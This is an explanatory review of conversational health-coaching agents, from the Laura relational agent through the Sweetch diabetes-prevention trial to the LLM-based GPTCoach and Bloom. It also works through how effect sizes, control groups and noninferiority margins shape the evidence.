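# Conversational Agents as Health Coaches: Acceptance, Effects, Risks and Evaluation

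## What a conversational health coach is and how one is studied

A conversational health coach is a computer program that exchanges text or speech with people in ordinary language to help them change how they eat, move or sleep, or cope with low mood and anxiety. Such programs are generally called conversational agents, and those that use text are called chatbots. Much of the interest in them arises because trained human coaches are scarce and expensive, while a program can hold many conversations at once, at any hour. Some of these coaches are research prototypes or products with a single health purpose, and others are general chatbots that people use for the same kind of help.

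### What a coach does

Health coaching helps people set and reach health goals through education, planning, feedback and encouragement. Wolever, Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Advancing a new evidence-based professional in health care*, use a stricter definition from a systematic review: patients at least partly choose their own goals, learn what they need to reach them and monitor their own behaviour, all within a relationship with a trained health professional. Taken literally, the last condition rules out software, but developers have tried to automate the others.

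Wolever and colleagues produced a list of tasks that human coaches perform, which 15 practising coaches drew up and 885 others rated for importance and frequency. The highest-rated tasks were agreeing goals with the client and breaking those goals into steps. The panel also insisted that the order of tasks should follow the client's needs, which makes coaching difficult to script.

Zhou, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Enhancing Health Coaching Dialogue in Low-Resource Settings*, built a coaching system from text messages between human coaches and 58 patients who wanted to be more active. The messages illustrate a typical exchange. At the start of each week, the coach found out what the patient was already doing, and the two agreed on a goal, such as walking 3,000 steps a day from Monday to Friday. They then planned when and where the patient would do it, and the patient rated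 their confidence in achieving it. For the rest of the week, the coach checked in, sent reminders, encouraged the patient and revised the goal if it proved unsuitable. The conversation averaged about 21 turns a week.

Four techniques recur in these programs:

- *Goal setting* turns a wish into a target. Many coaches use the SMART formula: specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound.
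- *Self-monitoring* means that people record their own behaviour, with a step counter or a diary for instance, and compare it with the goal.
- *Motivational interviewing* is a style of conversation that draws out a person's own reasons for changing and helps them work through mixed feelings.
- *Cognitive behavioural therapy* (CBT) is a psychotherapy that starts from the idea that thoughts influence feelings and behaviour. It teaches people to notice unhelpful thoughts and habits and try out alternatives.

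Motivational interviewing is probably the hardest of these to automate, because the right reply depends on the client's state at that moment. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out rules for training a coach to do this. If a client gives reasons to change ("change talk"), the coach should reinforce them. If the client is upset, the coach should acknowledge the feeling first and leave change for later. Their list of errors includes unsolicited advice, premature planning and arguing for change. For example, a chatbot that answers "I know I should exercise more" with a four-week training plan is giving unsolicited advice and planning too early.

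### Kinds of coach

A rule-based chatbot picks its replies from scripts that its designers wrote. Some let the user answer only from a menu. Others accept free text, match it to a keyword or likely intention, and return the prepared reply. Designers can check every line of a script before release, but users soon reach its limits. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, composes its own replies. It can respond to almost anything, but some of its replies will be false or unsuitable. Hybrid systems combine scripted modules with generated text.

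A coach can be purpose-built or general-purpose, and either kind can use an LLM. Woebot, a CBT chatbot that appears in many of the trials, is purpose-built because its makers designed and offered it for a particular health use. ChatGPT is general-purpose, whatever people use it for. A trial of a purpose-built coach tests a product with a defined purpose, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has no coaching programme to complete, and its user may ask about a recipe, chest pain and a family quarrel in one sitting.

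Coaches also differ in who decides when the conversation happens. Bai and colleagues (2026) separate routine coaches from on-demand assistants in *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a scoping review (a survey of what a field has studied). Routine coaches follow a set timetable, such as four sessions a week, while on-demand assistants wait until the user wants them. Of the 43 studies in the review, 27 tested routine coaches, 12 tested on-demand assistants and four tested a combination. The difference affects how to read usage figures, because a week of silence means missed sessions with a routine coach but may only mean that the user didn't need an on-demand assistant that week.

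### From Laura to language models

The field's early landmark is Laura, an animated exercise adviser. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard introduced the term "relational agent" for a program built to form a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. They reasoned that clients do better with human therapists and coaches they trust, so a program that earned trust might also get better results.

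Laura spoke aloud, gestured and changed her facial expression, but users replied by choosing phrases from a menu. Bickmore had tried speech recognition in an earlier project and found it nowhere near good enough for social conversation. Branching scripts covered 30 daily sessions of about ten minutes each. The program could store a fact, such as that a user liked exercising with a friend, and refer to it in a later session.

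Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 people to three groups for a month. Everyone got a pedometer, progress charts and educational pages. One group also talked daily to the full version of Laura, with small talk, humour and empathy, and another talked to a version without the social behaviour. People liked the sociable Laura more and formed a stronger bond with her. At the last session, 69% of her group chose the sentimental goodbye over the brief one, compared with 35% of the other Laura group. However, her group did not exercise more than the others. All three groups became more active during the month, but their activity fell again afterwards.

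One encouraging result came from the roughly 45 participants who had been least active. By the end, those with either version of Laura reached 30 minutes of activity on 5.7 days a week, compared with 3.4 days for those without her. But the researchers chose this subgroup only after finding that many participants were already active enough at the start, so the result is tentative and needs to be confirmed in another study.

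Users also complained that Laura repeated herself, and a few said that this reduced their motivation. *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, an interdisciplinary review, summarises a later trial by Bickmore's group in which more varied dialogue and storytelling increased use of the agent but had a negative effect on the behaviour it was meant to improve.

Research on lifestyle chatbots stayed small for years. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence chatbots for promoting physical activity* (Oh, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found only nine eligible studies up to November 2020, five of which used rule-based chatbots. The system that Zhou and colleagues built falls between rule-based chatbots and more recent coaches. One component tracked the details of the goal, another worked out the stage of the conversation, and small language models wrote the replies.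 For their 2026 coach, Long and colleagues trained two language models against each other, one as coach and one as client, and rewarded the client for utterances that the coach handled badly. The coach improved at motivational interviewing, as scored by a third model. Those scores don't show whether the coach gets anyone to walk more, and the Laura trial is a reason not to assume that it does.

### Four questions to ask of any coach

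*Acceptability* is how satisfactory users find a coach, and researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. Bickmore and Picard asked participants how much they liked Laura, and also used the Working Alliance Inventory, a 36-item form from psychotherapy research that measures the bond between helper and client and their agreement on tasks and goals. The standard form for ease of use is the System Usability Scale, on which 68 is about average. Four studies in the review by Bai and colleagues reported scores from 61.6 to 88.2.

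*Feasibility* is whether a coach can be delivered as planned, judged by uptake, completion and technical failures. Of Laura's 101 participants, 89 finished the month. Engagement is how much people use the coach, counted in days, minutes or messages. It is partly a measure of feasibility, but it can differ from completion. In one study in the scoping review, 90% of participants stayed to the end, but they completed only 63% of their weekly check-ins.

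*Effectiveness* is whether people's behaviour or health improves because of the coach. Outcomes include step counts, body weight, symptom scores and, for smokers, a biochemical test that confirms they have stopped. Testing whether the coach caused an improvement calls for a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people by chance to the coach or to a comparison group. In the Laura trial, exercise also increased in the group that never used the coach, so a before-and-after study would have wrongly attributed that increase to Laura.

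*Safety* is whether the coach causes harm. Researchers can count adverse events, such as injuries or worsening symptoms, and check the coach's replies for dangerous advice or missed emergencies. Oh and colleagues included adverse events in the outcomes they looked for, but Bickmore and Picard did not measure them.

### Effect sizes and comparison groups

Trials use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the effect size. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores:

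$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad SD_{\text{pooled}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{SD_1^2 + SD_2^2}{2}}$$

The approximation holds when the groups are about equal in size. Many papers report Hedges' *g*, which is the same quantity with a correction for small samples.

Liking for Laura averaged 5.21 (standard deviation 1.35) in the group with the sociable version and 4.61 (1.31) in the group with the plain one. Dividing the difference of 0.60 by the pooled standard deviation of 1.33 gives an effect size of about 0.45. By the usual convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this is a near-medium effect on acceptability. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the first group liked Laura more than the average person in the second did. The same calculation for behaviour in the same trial, measured as daily minutes of activity in the final days of the month (38.9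 against 41.1), gives about −0.12, a difference well within chance.

An effect size from a small pool of studies can be almost uninformative. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) estimated an effect on depression of 0.27 for rule-based chatbots and 0.41 for LLM chatbots. The LLM estimate comes from three studies, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.73 to 1.55. That interval is too wide to conclude that LLM chatbots work better.

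The measured effect of a health coach depends on the comparison group as well as the coach. A waitlist control group gets the treatment only after the study ends, while an active control group gets another real intervention during it. An effect size measures the difference between groups, so a treatment looks more effective when the comparison group does badly, as people on waitlists tend to do. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials of therapy with human support. The average effect was 0.95 against a waitlist and 0.63 against usual care. People on waitlists improved by 0.37 over the course of a trial, and people in usual care by 0.64. This gap of 0.27 accounts for most of the 0.32 difference in effect sizes, and the researchers found little evidence that the therapy groups fared differently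 between the two kinds of trial. One possible explanation is that people on a waitlist put off changing until their turn comes.

Usual care is not quite an active control, and effects seem to be smaller still against controls that are. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites a review of depression trials in which Mohr and colleagues found the smallest effects where the control was active. For chatbots, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that university students with a chatbot ended up about 0.4 better on depression and anxiety than students on waitlists or with other low-intensity comparisons. Two other trials compared a chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, and found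 no reliable advantage for MYLO. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the uncertainty from only two trials is very wide and MYLO is not the chatbot that did well against waitlists.

Waitlists tend to inflate results, but not in every set of trials. In the meta-analysis *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, the effect on depression was 0.60 in trials with active controls and 0.49 in trials with passive ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Trials with different controls also differ in their chatbots and participants, and either can outweigh the effect of the control group.

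### The 2026 scoping review

The review by Bai and colleagues is the broadest of text-based coaching chatbots. It covers 43 studies, 14 of them randomised controlled trials, in eight areas: physical activity, diet, sleep, weight, sitting time, stress, smoking and alcohol. Engagement was the most common measure, used in 37 studies, while 33 measured change in health behaviour. None reported costs. In ten studies, participants used the chatbot only once.

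The 33 studies with behaviour outcomes yielded 120 comparisons, of which 98 (82%) were positive and 43 (36%) showed a moderate or larger effect. The 82% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because "positive" includes improvements too small to be statistically significant, and some comparisons are of the same people before and after, with no control group. The 36% figure is flawed because the reviewers counted anything above 0.5 as moderate, even for odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, as well as for standardised differences. (At least two of the odds ratios have symmetrical confidence intervals, which suggests that they are mislabelled logarithms of odds ratios.) The reviewers call the evidence exploratory and say it is mainly about activity, smoking, stress and diet in adults without a clinical condition.

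The scoping review also covers an earlier generation of software. Its search ended on 13 March 2024. All 43 studies count as "AI chatbots", but more than half used no-code platforms such as Google Dialogflow and IBM Watson, and the only GPT model the reviewers mention among the self-designed systems is GPT-2 XL. They recommend that future research try generative models. Researchers have since done so, at least for mental health. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, includes 14 RCTs with 6,314 participants, as many trials as the scoping review found for all eight behaviours together.

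The larger gap is that the reviewers' proposed scheme for judging chatbots has no heading for harm to the user. Its five headings are technical performance (which includes privacy and security), usability, engagement, behaviour change and cost. A coach could do well on all five while giving a few people advice that injures them, because a rare injury barely changes an average.

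## Automated against human coaching in diabetes prevention

Earlier trials of digital diabetes-prevention programmes often gave the comparison group only a single class or some brief reading material, according to Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues (2024) in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*. Such trials don't show whether a doctor should refer a patient to an app or to a human coach. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University therefore compared the two directly, randomly assigning 368 adults to an app called Sweetch or to a programme led by human coaches (*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, by Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025). A year later, almost exactly the same share of each group had reached a standard benchmark for lowering the risk of diabetes, but participants liked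 the human programme better. The app did not hold conversations, so its success is only limited evidence about chatbots.

### Prediabetes and the benchmark

People with prediabetes have blood sugar above the normal range but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), Johns Hopkins Medicine's press release for the trial, reports that 97.6 million adults in the United States have prediabetes. A common test for it is HbA1c, which measures the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached. Red blood cells live for about three months, so HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over that period. A result from 5.7% to 6.4% indicates prediabetes, and 6.5% or more indicates diabetes.

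The standard treatment is the Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP), a year-long course on diet, exercise and weight loss. In its original trial, the DPP cut new cases of diabetes by 58%. In *A Novel Approach for Fully Automated, Personalized Health Coaching*, Everett, Kane and colleagues (2018) put the direct cost of the trial version at about $1,400 per person a year, more than half of it for staff. Abusamaan and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4% of eligible adults take part in the DPP.

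The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which accredits these programmes, sets the benchmark that the trial used. Participants reached it if their HbA1c stayed below 6.5% all year and, at 12 months, they had done at least one of the following:

- lost at least 5% of their body weight (4.5 kg for someone who weighs 90 kg)
- lost at least 4% and averaged at least 150 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week
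- lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points, if it was in the prediabetes range at the start.

This composite outcome counts several different results as success, and it is a stand-in for diabetes itself. In Consultant360's interview *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Coaching in Diabetes Prevention*, the trial's leader, Nestoras Mathioudakis, said that 5 to 10% of people with prediabetes develop diabetes each year. At that rate, a one-year trial of this size would see too few new cases for a useful comparison.

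The activity threshold was not very demanding for these participants. Among 151 app users whose data the researchers later analysed, median activity at the start was 250 minutes a week, so for many of them the second route depended mainly on losing the weight.

### The two programmes

The human-led group got a place on one of four local CDC-recognised programmes. Trained lifestyle coaches taught groups by video, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, in at least 16 weekly sessions followed by less frequent ones. The app group got the Sweetch app and a Bluetooth scale, with no human coach. The app tracked weight and activity, offered lessons and leaderboards, and sent phone notifications.

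After making the referral, the researchers left people alone, as a busy family doctor would. The design favoured the human programmes in some ways. The researchers paid the fees and paused enrolment whenever no new class was due within 30 days, so participants probably waited less than ordinary patients do.

The notifications are the part of Sweetch that uses AI. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty for each result, and shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Abusamaan and colleagues describe a repeating loop:

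1. The app collects data. Some arrives automatically, such as steps, sleep, location and calendar entries, and the user supplies the rest, such as meals.
2. From these data the software estimates what is getting in the user's way. It sorts obstacles into lack of capability, opportunity or motivation. A full calendar, for instance, points to a lack of opportunity.
3. It picks a message that uses a suitable technique, such as a prompt, a plan or feedback on progress.
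4. It checks whether the user acted on the message and adjusts later messages accordingly.

Everett and colleagues give examples from an earlier version of the app. It suggested exercise only when the calendar showed free time, recommended activities suited to nearby places such as a park, and sent reminders about weight only when the user was at home. If someone tended to walk after a cheerful message at lunchtime but ignored evening messages, the algorithm would send more cheerful lunchtime messages.

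In the talk slides *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, Mathioudakis (2026) describes the algorithm as learning which prompts, content and timing drew engagement. Engagement is a more immediate reward than weight or HbA1c, but a notification could increase it without improving either.

### What "noninferior" means here

Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, break the result down by component:

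| | App | Human-led programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the composite benchmark | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 31 of 183 (16.9%) | 37 of 185 (20.0%) |
| Lost at least 4% and was active for 150 minutes a week | 23 of 183 (12.6%) | 23 of 185 (12.4%) |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 35 of 130 (26.9%) |
| Started the programme | 171 of 183 (93.4%) | 153 of 185 (82.7%) |
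| Completed the programme | 117 of 183 (63.9%) | 93 of 185 (50.3%) |

(The review's abstract gives 12.6% and 12.4% as the trial's combined outcome, but those figures are for the weight-and-activity route alone.)

Similar percentages don't prove that two treatments work equally well, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference. A noninferiority trial addresses this by testing whether the new treatment could be worse than the old one by more than a tolerable amount. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes that amount, the noninferiority margin, as the efficacy people are willing to give up for other advantages, such as convenience or lower cost.

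The Johns Hopkins researchers set their margin at 15 percentage points before the trial. The hypothesis they then had to reject was that the app's success rate was at least 15 points lower than the human programme's. The observed difference was 31.7% minus 31.9%, or −0.2 points. To allow for chance, one calculates the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary from trial to trial:

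$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.317 \times 0.683}{183} + \frac{0.319 \times 0.681}{185}} \approx 0.0486$$

The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference:

$$-0.002 - 1.645 \times 0.0486 \approx -0.082$$

This matches the published limit of −8.2 points, which is above −15, so the app met the criterion for noninferiority. The data are compatible with an app that is several points worse or several points better than human coaching, so when Mathioudakis called the results identical in the Consultant360 interview, that was fair only as a description of the two percentages.

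The 15-point margin is wide. Abusamaan and colleagues expected 30 to 40% of each group to succeed, but they calculated their sample size by assuming that half would, because that assumption requires the largest sample. If half of the human-led group had succeeded, a loss of 15 points would have meant losing three in ten successes. At the 31.9% the group achieved, it would mean losing almost half, and an app with a true success rate of only 17% would fall within the margin. However, with a lower limit of −8.2, the app would also have passed with a margin of 10 points, though not with one of 5.

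The lack of an untreated group is a harder problem, because nobody knows how many participants would have reached the benchmark without coaching. *Keeping phase III tuberculosis trials relevant* gives the usual rule that the margin should be considerably smaller than the standard treatment's benefit over no treatment. That benefit may have been modest here. In Alive-PD, a trial of another automated programme described in *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, average HbA1c fell by 0.18 points over six months among people who got only usual care. That is close to the 0.2-point fall that counted as success at Johns Hopkins.

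If 20% of the Johns Hopkins participants would have reached the benchmark anyway, the human programme added about 12 points, and a margin of 15 would be too wide to rule out an app that did nothing. The observed limit of −8.2 would still imply some benefit from the app. If the uncoached rate were 25%, however, even the observed limit would not rule out an app with no benefit. According to the Johns Hopkins press release, the app reduced the risk of diabetes about as much as human-led programmes did. The trial supports the claim of similarity, but the evidence for a reduction in risk has to come from earlier trials of the DPP.

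Mo and colleagues explain that people who don't take up their assigned treatment usually make noninferiority easier to show, because they shrink the difference between the groups. In this trial, 32 of the 185 people in the human-led group never started, and about half didn't complete the programme. The main analysis still counted them in the group they were randomly assigned to, an approach called intention-to-treat. That is the right analysis for a doctor choosing where to refer patients, since ordinary patients also fail to turn up, but it is less informative about which programme works better for someone who sticks with it. Comparing only the completers wouldn't answer that question either, because people who complete a course of classes may differ from people who keep using an app.

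### Easier to start, but less liked

The app's clearest advantage was that more people started it. Mathioudakis told Consultant360 that the human programmes had to gather enough people before starting a class, and that many participants had trouble fitting the classes into their schedules. According to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, the median wait was 11 days for the app and 26 for the human programmes. The app's wait could have been even shorter, but the researchers held back the scale and instructions for about the first week to measure how active people were beforehand.

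The completion rates are harder to compare because completion meant different things in the two groups. In the human-led group, it meant attending at least eight sessions in the first six months and staying with the programme for at least nine months. In the app group, it meant using the app in at least eight weeks of the first six months and still using it at least nine months after installing it. Opening an app takes less effort than attending a class. About half of the 13.7-point gap in completion also arose because a larger share of people started the app programme. Among those who started, 68% completed the app programme and 61% completed the human-led one.

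Ekwunife and colleagues point out that higher completion did not lead to better health outcomes. A health system might still value it, because a programme that people can start promptly may reach some who would never join a class. But the trial recruited volunteers who had agreed to either option, so it can't show how many other patients would take up an app.

The researchers also surveyed participants about the programmes, and Benjamin Lalani and colleagues published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to EMJ's summary of the paper, the human-led programme scored higher in every domain of a 30-item questionnaire, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction. The app's highest domain score was below the human-led programme's lowest. At 12 months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human-led group would have preferred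 the app.

Participants clearly leaned towards human coaching, although almost a third of those who had a human coach would rather have had the app. Each group was comparing a programme it had been offered with one it had not, so the answers partly reflect how people imagined the alternative. The human programme also brought people together in live groups, and some may have valued the other participants as much as the coach.

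Poor usability alone does not explain the problem. In the 2018 pilot by Everett and colleagues, an earlier version of the app scored a median of 78 on the System Usability Scale, well above average. That pilot had no human-led group for comparison, however, and people can find an app easy to use but still miss having someone to talk to.

In the trial, the app group was less satisfied than the human-coached group but no less successful, and it was more likely to keep going. Convenience may have mattered more than enjoyment for completion, although the trial didn't test this. Mathioudakis told Consultant360 that researchers should now try to predict which format suits which person. His team had expected younger, more technically confident people to do better with the app and older people to do better with a human coach, but the heaviest app users were older.

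### Why heavier users did better

*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) analysed 151 people from the app group, excluding those who lacked results at 12 months or had started medication that could affect the outcome. It measured engagement as the number of days on which a person opened the app during the first 11 months. The median was 98 days, but a quarter of the participants opened it on 34 days or fewer, and another quarter on 232 or more. Use declined over the year.

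The researchers divided the participants into three groups of similar size by the number of days they opened the app. Those who opened it on more than 175 days were more likely to reach the benchmark than those who opened it on 49 days or fewer, with an odds ratio of 2.59 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 6.01). Odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who don't, so this does not mean that heavy users were 2.59 times as likely to succeed. If 25% of light users reached the benchmark, for example, this ratio would mean that about 46% of heavy users did.

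The analysis can't show that getting people to open the app more often would improve their health, because participants were assigned at random to receive the app but not to how much they used it. The association could have arisen in at least two other ways.

The first is reverse causation. Someone who is losing weight may open the app because they enjoy seeing their progress on the weight chart, while someone whose weight is stuck may stop looking. The total days of use over 11 months can't show whether use affected weight or weight affected use, because the count includes many days after the weight began to change.

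The other is confounding, in which a third factor affects both use and results. A highly motivated person might open the app every day and also eat less, and would perhaps have lost the weight without the app. At the start, heavy users were older than light users (median age 65 against 52) and had a lower body mass index (weight relative to height). Lalani and colleagues repeated the main analysis, adjusting for initial body mass index, HbA1c and activity, and got similar results. They did not adjust for age, because too few people had reached the benchmark for the model to handle more variables, and they had no measure of motivation.

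There are other reasons for caution. Moderate users showed no statistically significant advantage over light users on any outcome. Heavy use was not significantly associated with physical activity, one of the main things the app was meant to increase. Counting the days on which people opened the app also misses those who went for a walk after reading a notification on the lock screen. The researchers chose their definition of engagement after the trial had ended, and they call the analysis exploratory. Yet they describe engagement as an important mechanism through which such apps may work, which goes further than the data justify. A better test would randomly assign some users to receive extra encouragement to open the app and see whether their health improved more than that of the others.

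### What carries over to conversational coaches

The trial tested Sweetch as a package, so it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Participants gave more credit to the simpler parts. Of the 128 who answered a survey at 12 months, half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and 47% said the same of weight tracking. Only 29% said so of the notifications, which reinforcement learning controlled. People can't always tell what influenced them, and those who had given up on the app were probably less likely to answer. But the one other study with a comparison group in the review by Ekwunife and colleagues is consistent with their answers. Adults in rural India received two WhatsApp messages a week, and messages personalised by AI did no better than fixed ones for body mass index or activity. That study did not assign participants randomly, so it is weaker evidence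 than the Johns Hopkins trial.

Sweetch used no large language model and could not hold a conversation. A user who ignored a suggestion because of a sore knee could not explain this and agree on a different plan, as they could with a human coach. The result suggests that an automated programme can do about as well as a human-led one on this benchmark without conversation, which makes it harder to assume that adding a chatbot would improve the outcome. It doesn't show that chatbots can match human coaches.

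Conversation might still improve satisfaction. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds April 3, 2026* (2026), a summary of Mathioudakis's talk, raises the possibility that language models could supply some of the trust and human connection that automated programmes lack. His slides mention a "Sweetch 2.0" with a language model. Laura's example suggests treating satisfaction and behaviour change as separate aims, since her social behaviour made people like her more without making them exercise more. There is very little direct evidence on chatbots for diabetes prevention. Ekwunife and colleagues found only two studies, with 13 and 23 adolescents, and neither measured clinical outcomes.

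The trial is also a limited guide to safety. Abusamaan and colleagues excluded people with major psychiatric disorders, dementia, eating disorders, alcohol or drug abuse, or unstable heart disease. These were sensible precautions, but an app on general release has no research coordinator to screen its users. Some of them will have an eating disorder, and encouragement to lose weight could harm them. The trial was also small. Even if none of the 183 people in the app group had been seriously injured by following its advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 60. A language model that composes its own advice would add risks that Sweetch's notifications did not have.

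The company was also free to update Sweetch during the trial, and it added features such as meal logging with automatic recognition of food in photographs. Participants who joined at different times therefore used somewhat different versions, and the result applies to the series of versions rather than to one fixed product. Replacing the notifications with a chatbot would be a much larger change and would require a new trial. To measure what conversation adds, that trial would need to compare the same coach with and without it, as some researchers have done with exercise coaches.

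## Exercise coaches built on language models

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested what conversation adds to an exercise app by giving two groups the same app for four weeks, with a chatbot in only one group's version. The chatbot group spent 5.6 times as long in the app and became more satisfied with how active they were, but their watches recorded about as much activity as the other group's. Two studies from 2026 found a similar mismatch between how people felt about a chatbot and how much they walked.

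### Before language models

Older chatbots seem to have got people moving a little more. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of chatbots on lifestyle behaviours* (Singh and colleagues, 2023) pooled trials on exercise, diet and sleep. It covered 19 trials and found an average gain of 735 steps a day, according to *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026). This is roughly seven minutes of walking, a modest but worthwhile change for an inactive person.

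The chatbots in that review predate LLMs. Li and colleagues describe users who grew frustrated when a chatbot misunderstood them, and others who stopped using it. An earlier review of exercise chatbots, cited in *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024), found that the most common complaints were about the software's limits, such as accepting only multiple-choice answers. LLMs removed that restriction, so it was reasonable to expect better results from them. However, the 735-step average is weak evidence of the effect of conversation itself, because a chatbot usually comes with goals, reminders and step tracking, any of which could account for the gain.

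### How GPTCoach conducts an interview

Bloom's coach grew out of GPTCoach, a chatbot that the same Stanford University group built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers began by interviewing 12 health professionals, including coaches, personal trainers and physical therapists, and 10 potential clients. The professionals saw their job as helping clients find their own solutions. "We're not advice givers," one said. With ordinary prompting, however, GPT-4 strayed from the agenda and gave unsolicited advice.

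GPTCoach therefore splits the work of replying into smaller jobs, each with its own prompt:

1. One prompt checks whether the current topic is finished. The topics follow the opening session of Active Choices, a Stanford coaching programme usually delivered by telephone, and run from past experience, barriers and injuries to motivation, goals and advice.
2. Another prompt picks one of 11 techniques from motivational interviewing, such as asking a question, reflecting the client's words back or asking permission to advise. The model then writes a reply that uses it.
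3. A last prompt decides whether the reply needs the client's own data. If it does, the software retrieves figures from up to three months of iPhone or Apple Watch records, summarises them in text for the model and shows the client a chart.

Sixteen people tried GPTCoach in a single supervised session of about an hour. They rated it 4.8 out of 5 for making them feel supported and 4.6 for personalised advice, but 3.9 for relevant use of data and 3.7 for new insights. The data sometimes helped. When one participant mentioned feeling depressed without exercise, the chatbot pointed out that they had done 35 workouts in the past month. At other times it displayed a chart but did not discuss it, or treated a doubtful step count as accurate.

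Six trained coders also classified GPTCoach's behaviour with a standard scheme for assessing human counsellors. Only 6.7% of the coded behaviours conflicted with motivational interviewing. The paper emphasises that the other 93% were consistent or neutral, which is a little flattering because almost a third of all behaviours gave information, and the scheme counts that as neutral. One experienced coder compared GPTCoach to a counsellor in training. When a client gave a reason to change, it tended to answer with encouragement or advice, whereas a skilled interviewer would have prompted the client to say more. GPTCoach's messages were also two to three times as long as the client's.

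The extra prompts made a difference. The researchers took the opening of each participant's conversation, added ten simulated barriers to exercise, and had GPTCoach and plain GPT-4 reply to all 160 versions. A coder who didn't know which system wrote each reply found persuasion without permission in 43% of GPT-4's replies and 8% of GPTCoach's. GPTCoach asked a question in 98% of its replies, compared with 20% for GPT-4. In this comparison, describing a coach in the instructions was not enough to make a general-purpose model practice motivational interviewing, though newer models may behave differently.

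None of this shows that GPTCoach makes anyone more active. A one-hour session could not test that, and the researchers did not try.

### Bloom with and without its language model

Bloom extends GPTCoach's coaching to several weeks. Its coach, a cartoon bee called Beebo, runs on GPT-4o. Beebo works out a weekly plan with the user, reviews progress at a weekly check-in and is available to chat in between. The software summarizes each conversation and gives Beebo the summary for the next one. The rest of the app is more conventional, with activity tracking, charts, notifications and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grows as the user completes the plan.

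The control group got the same app without the LLM. They typed answers to the same questions about motives and barriers, but the app did not use those answers. They built their own weekly plans from a menu, received standard notifications on the same timetable, and also had the garden. This is a much stronger comparison than a waitlist, because the control app already contained several techniques that help people exercise. However, it does not completely isolate the effect of conversation, because the LLM also produced personalised notifications and written summaries for the other group.

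The researchers screened 2,397 people, found 342 eligible and enrolled 56. Two dropped out in the first week, leaving 26 people with Bloom and 28 with the control app. All owned an Apple Watch, had low or moderate activity levels and were at least thinking about exercising more. They received $126 to $250 for taking part, which probably helps explain why so few left.

| | Bloom | App without LLM |
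|---|---|---|
| Time in app, first day to last | 428 to 146 seconds | 126 to 12 seconds |
| Active for 150 minutes a week, before and during the study | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |
| Belief that one's activity is good for one's health | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with own activity | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Satisfaction with physical health | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Enjoyment of exercise | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in being able to exercise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
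| Usability score (out of 100) | −11.6 | −4.7 |

(Changes in beliefs, satisfaction, enjoyment and confidence are in points on survey scales.)

Some increase in use was inevitable because chatting takes time, but the Bloom group also spent longer on every other screen, which suggests they were more interested in the app as a whole. They made more varied plans, with 3.8 kinds of activity a week compared with 2.5, and completed slightly more of what they had planned (87% compared with 83%).

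The share of people who were active for 150 minutes a week rose more steeply with Bloom, though from a lower start. Only 36 participants had enough data on exercise minutes for the main analysis, so a few individuals could account for the difference. All 54 had enough step data. The main model estimated that Bloom users started at 692 fewer steps a day than the comparison group, and that the gap shifted in their favour by 229 steps a day each week. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

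Jörke and colleagues interpret the −692 as a sign that the control group was more active on average during the study. Their supplement numbers the weeks from 1 to 4, though, and on that coding −692 is the gap projected back to week zero:

$$\text{gap in week } w = -692 + 229w$$

The gap is then −463 steps in week 1 and +224 in week 4, and averages only about −120 over the four weeks. The same calculation slightly favours Bloom for energy burned and exercise minutes. The study is best read as having detected no difference in either direction.

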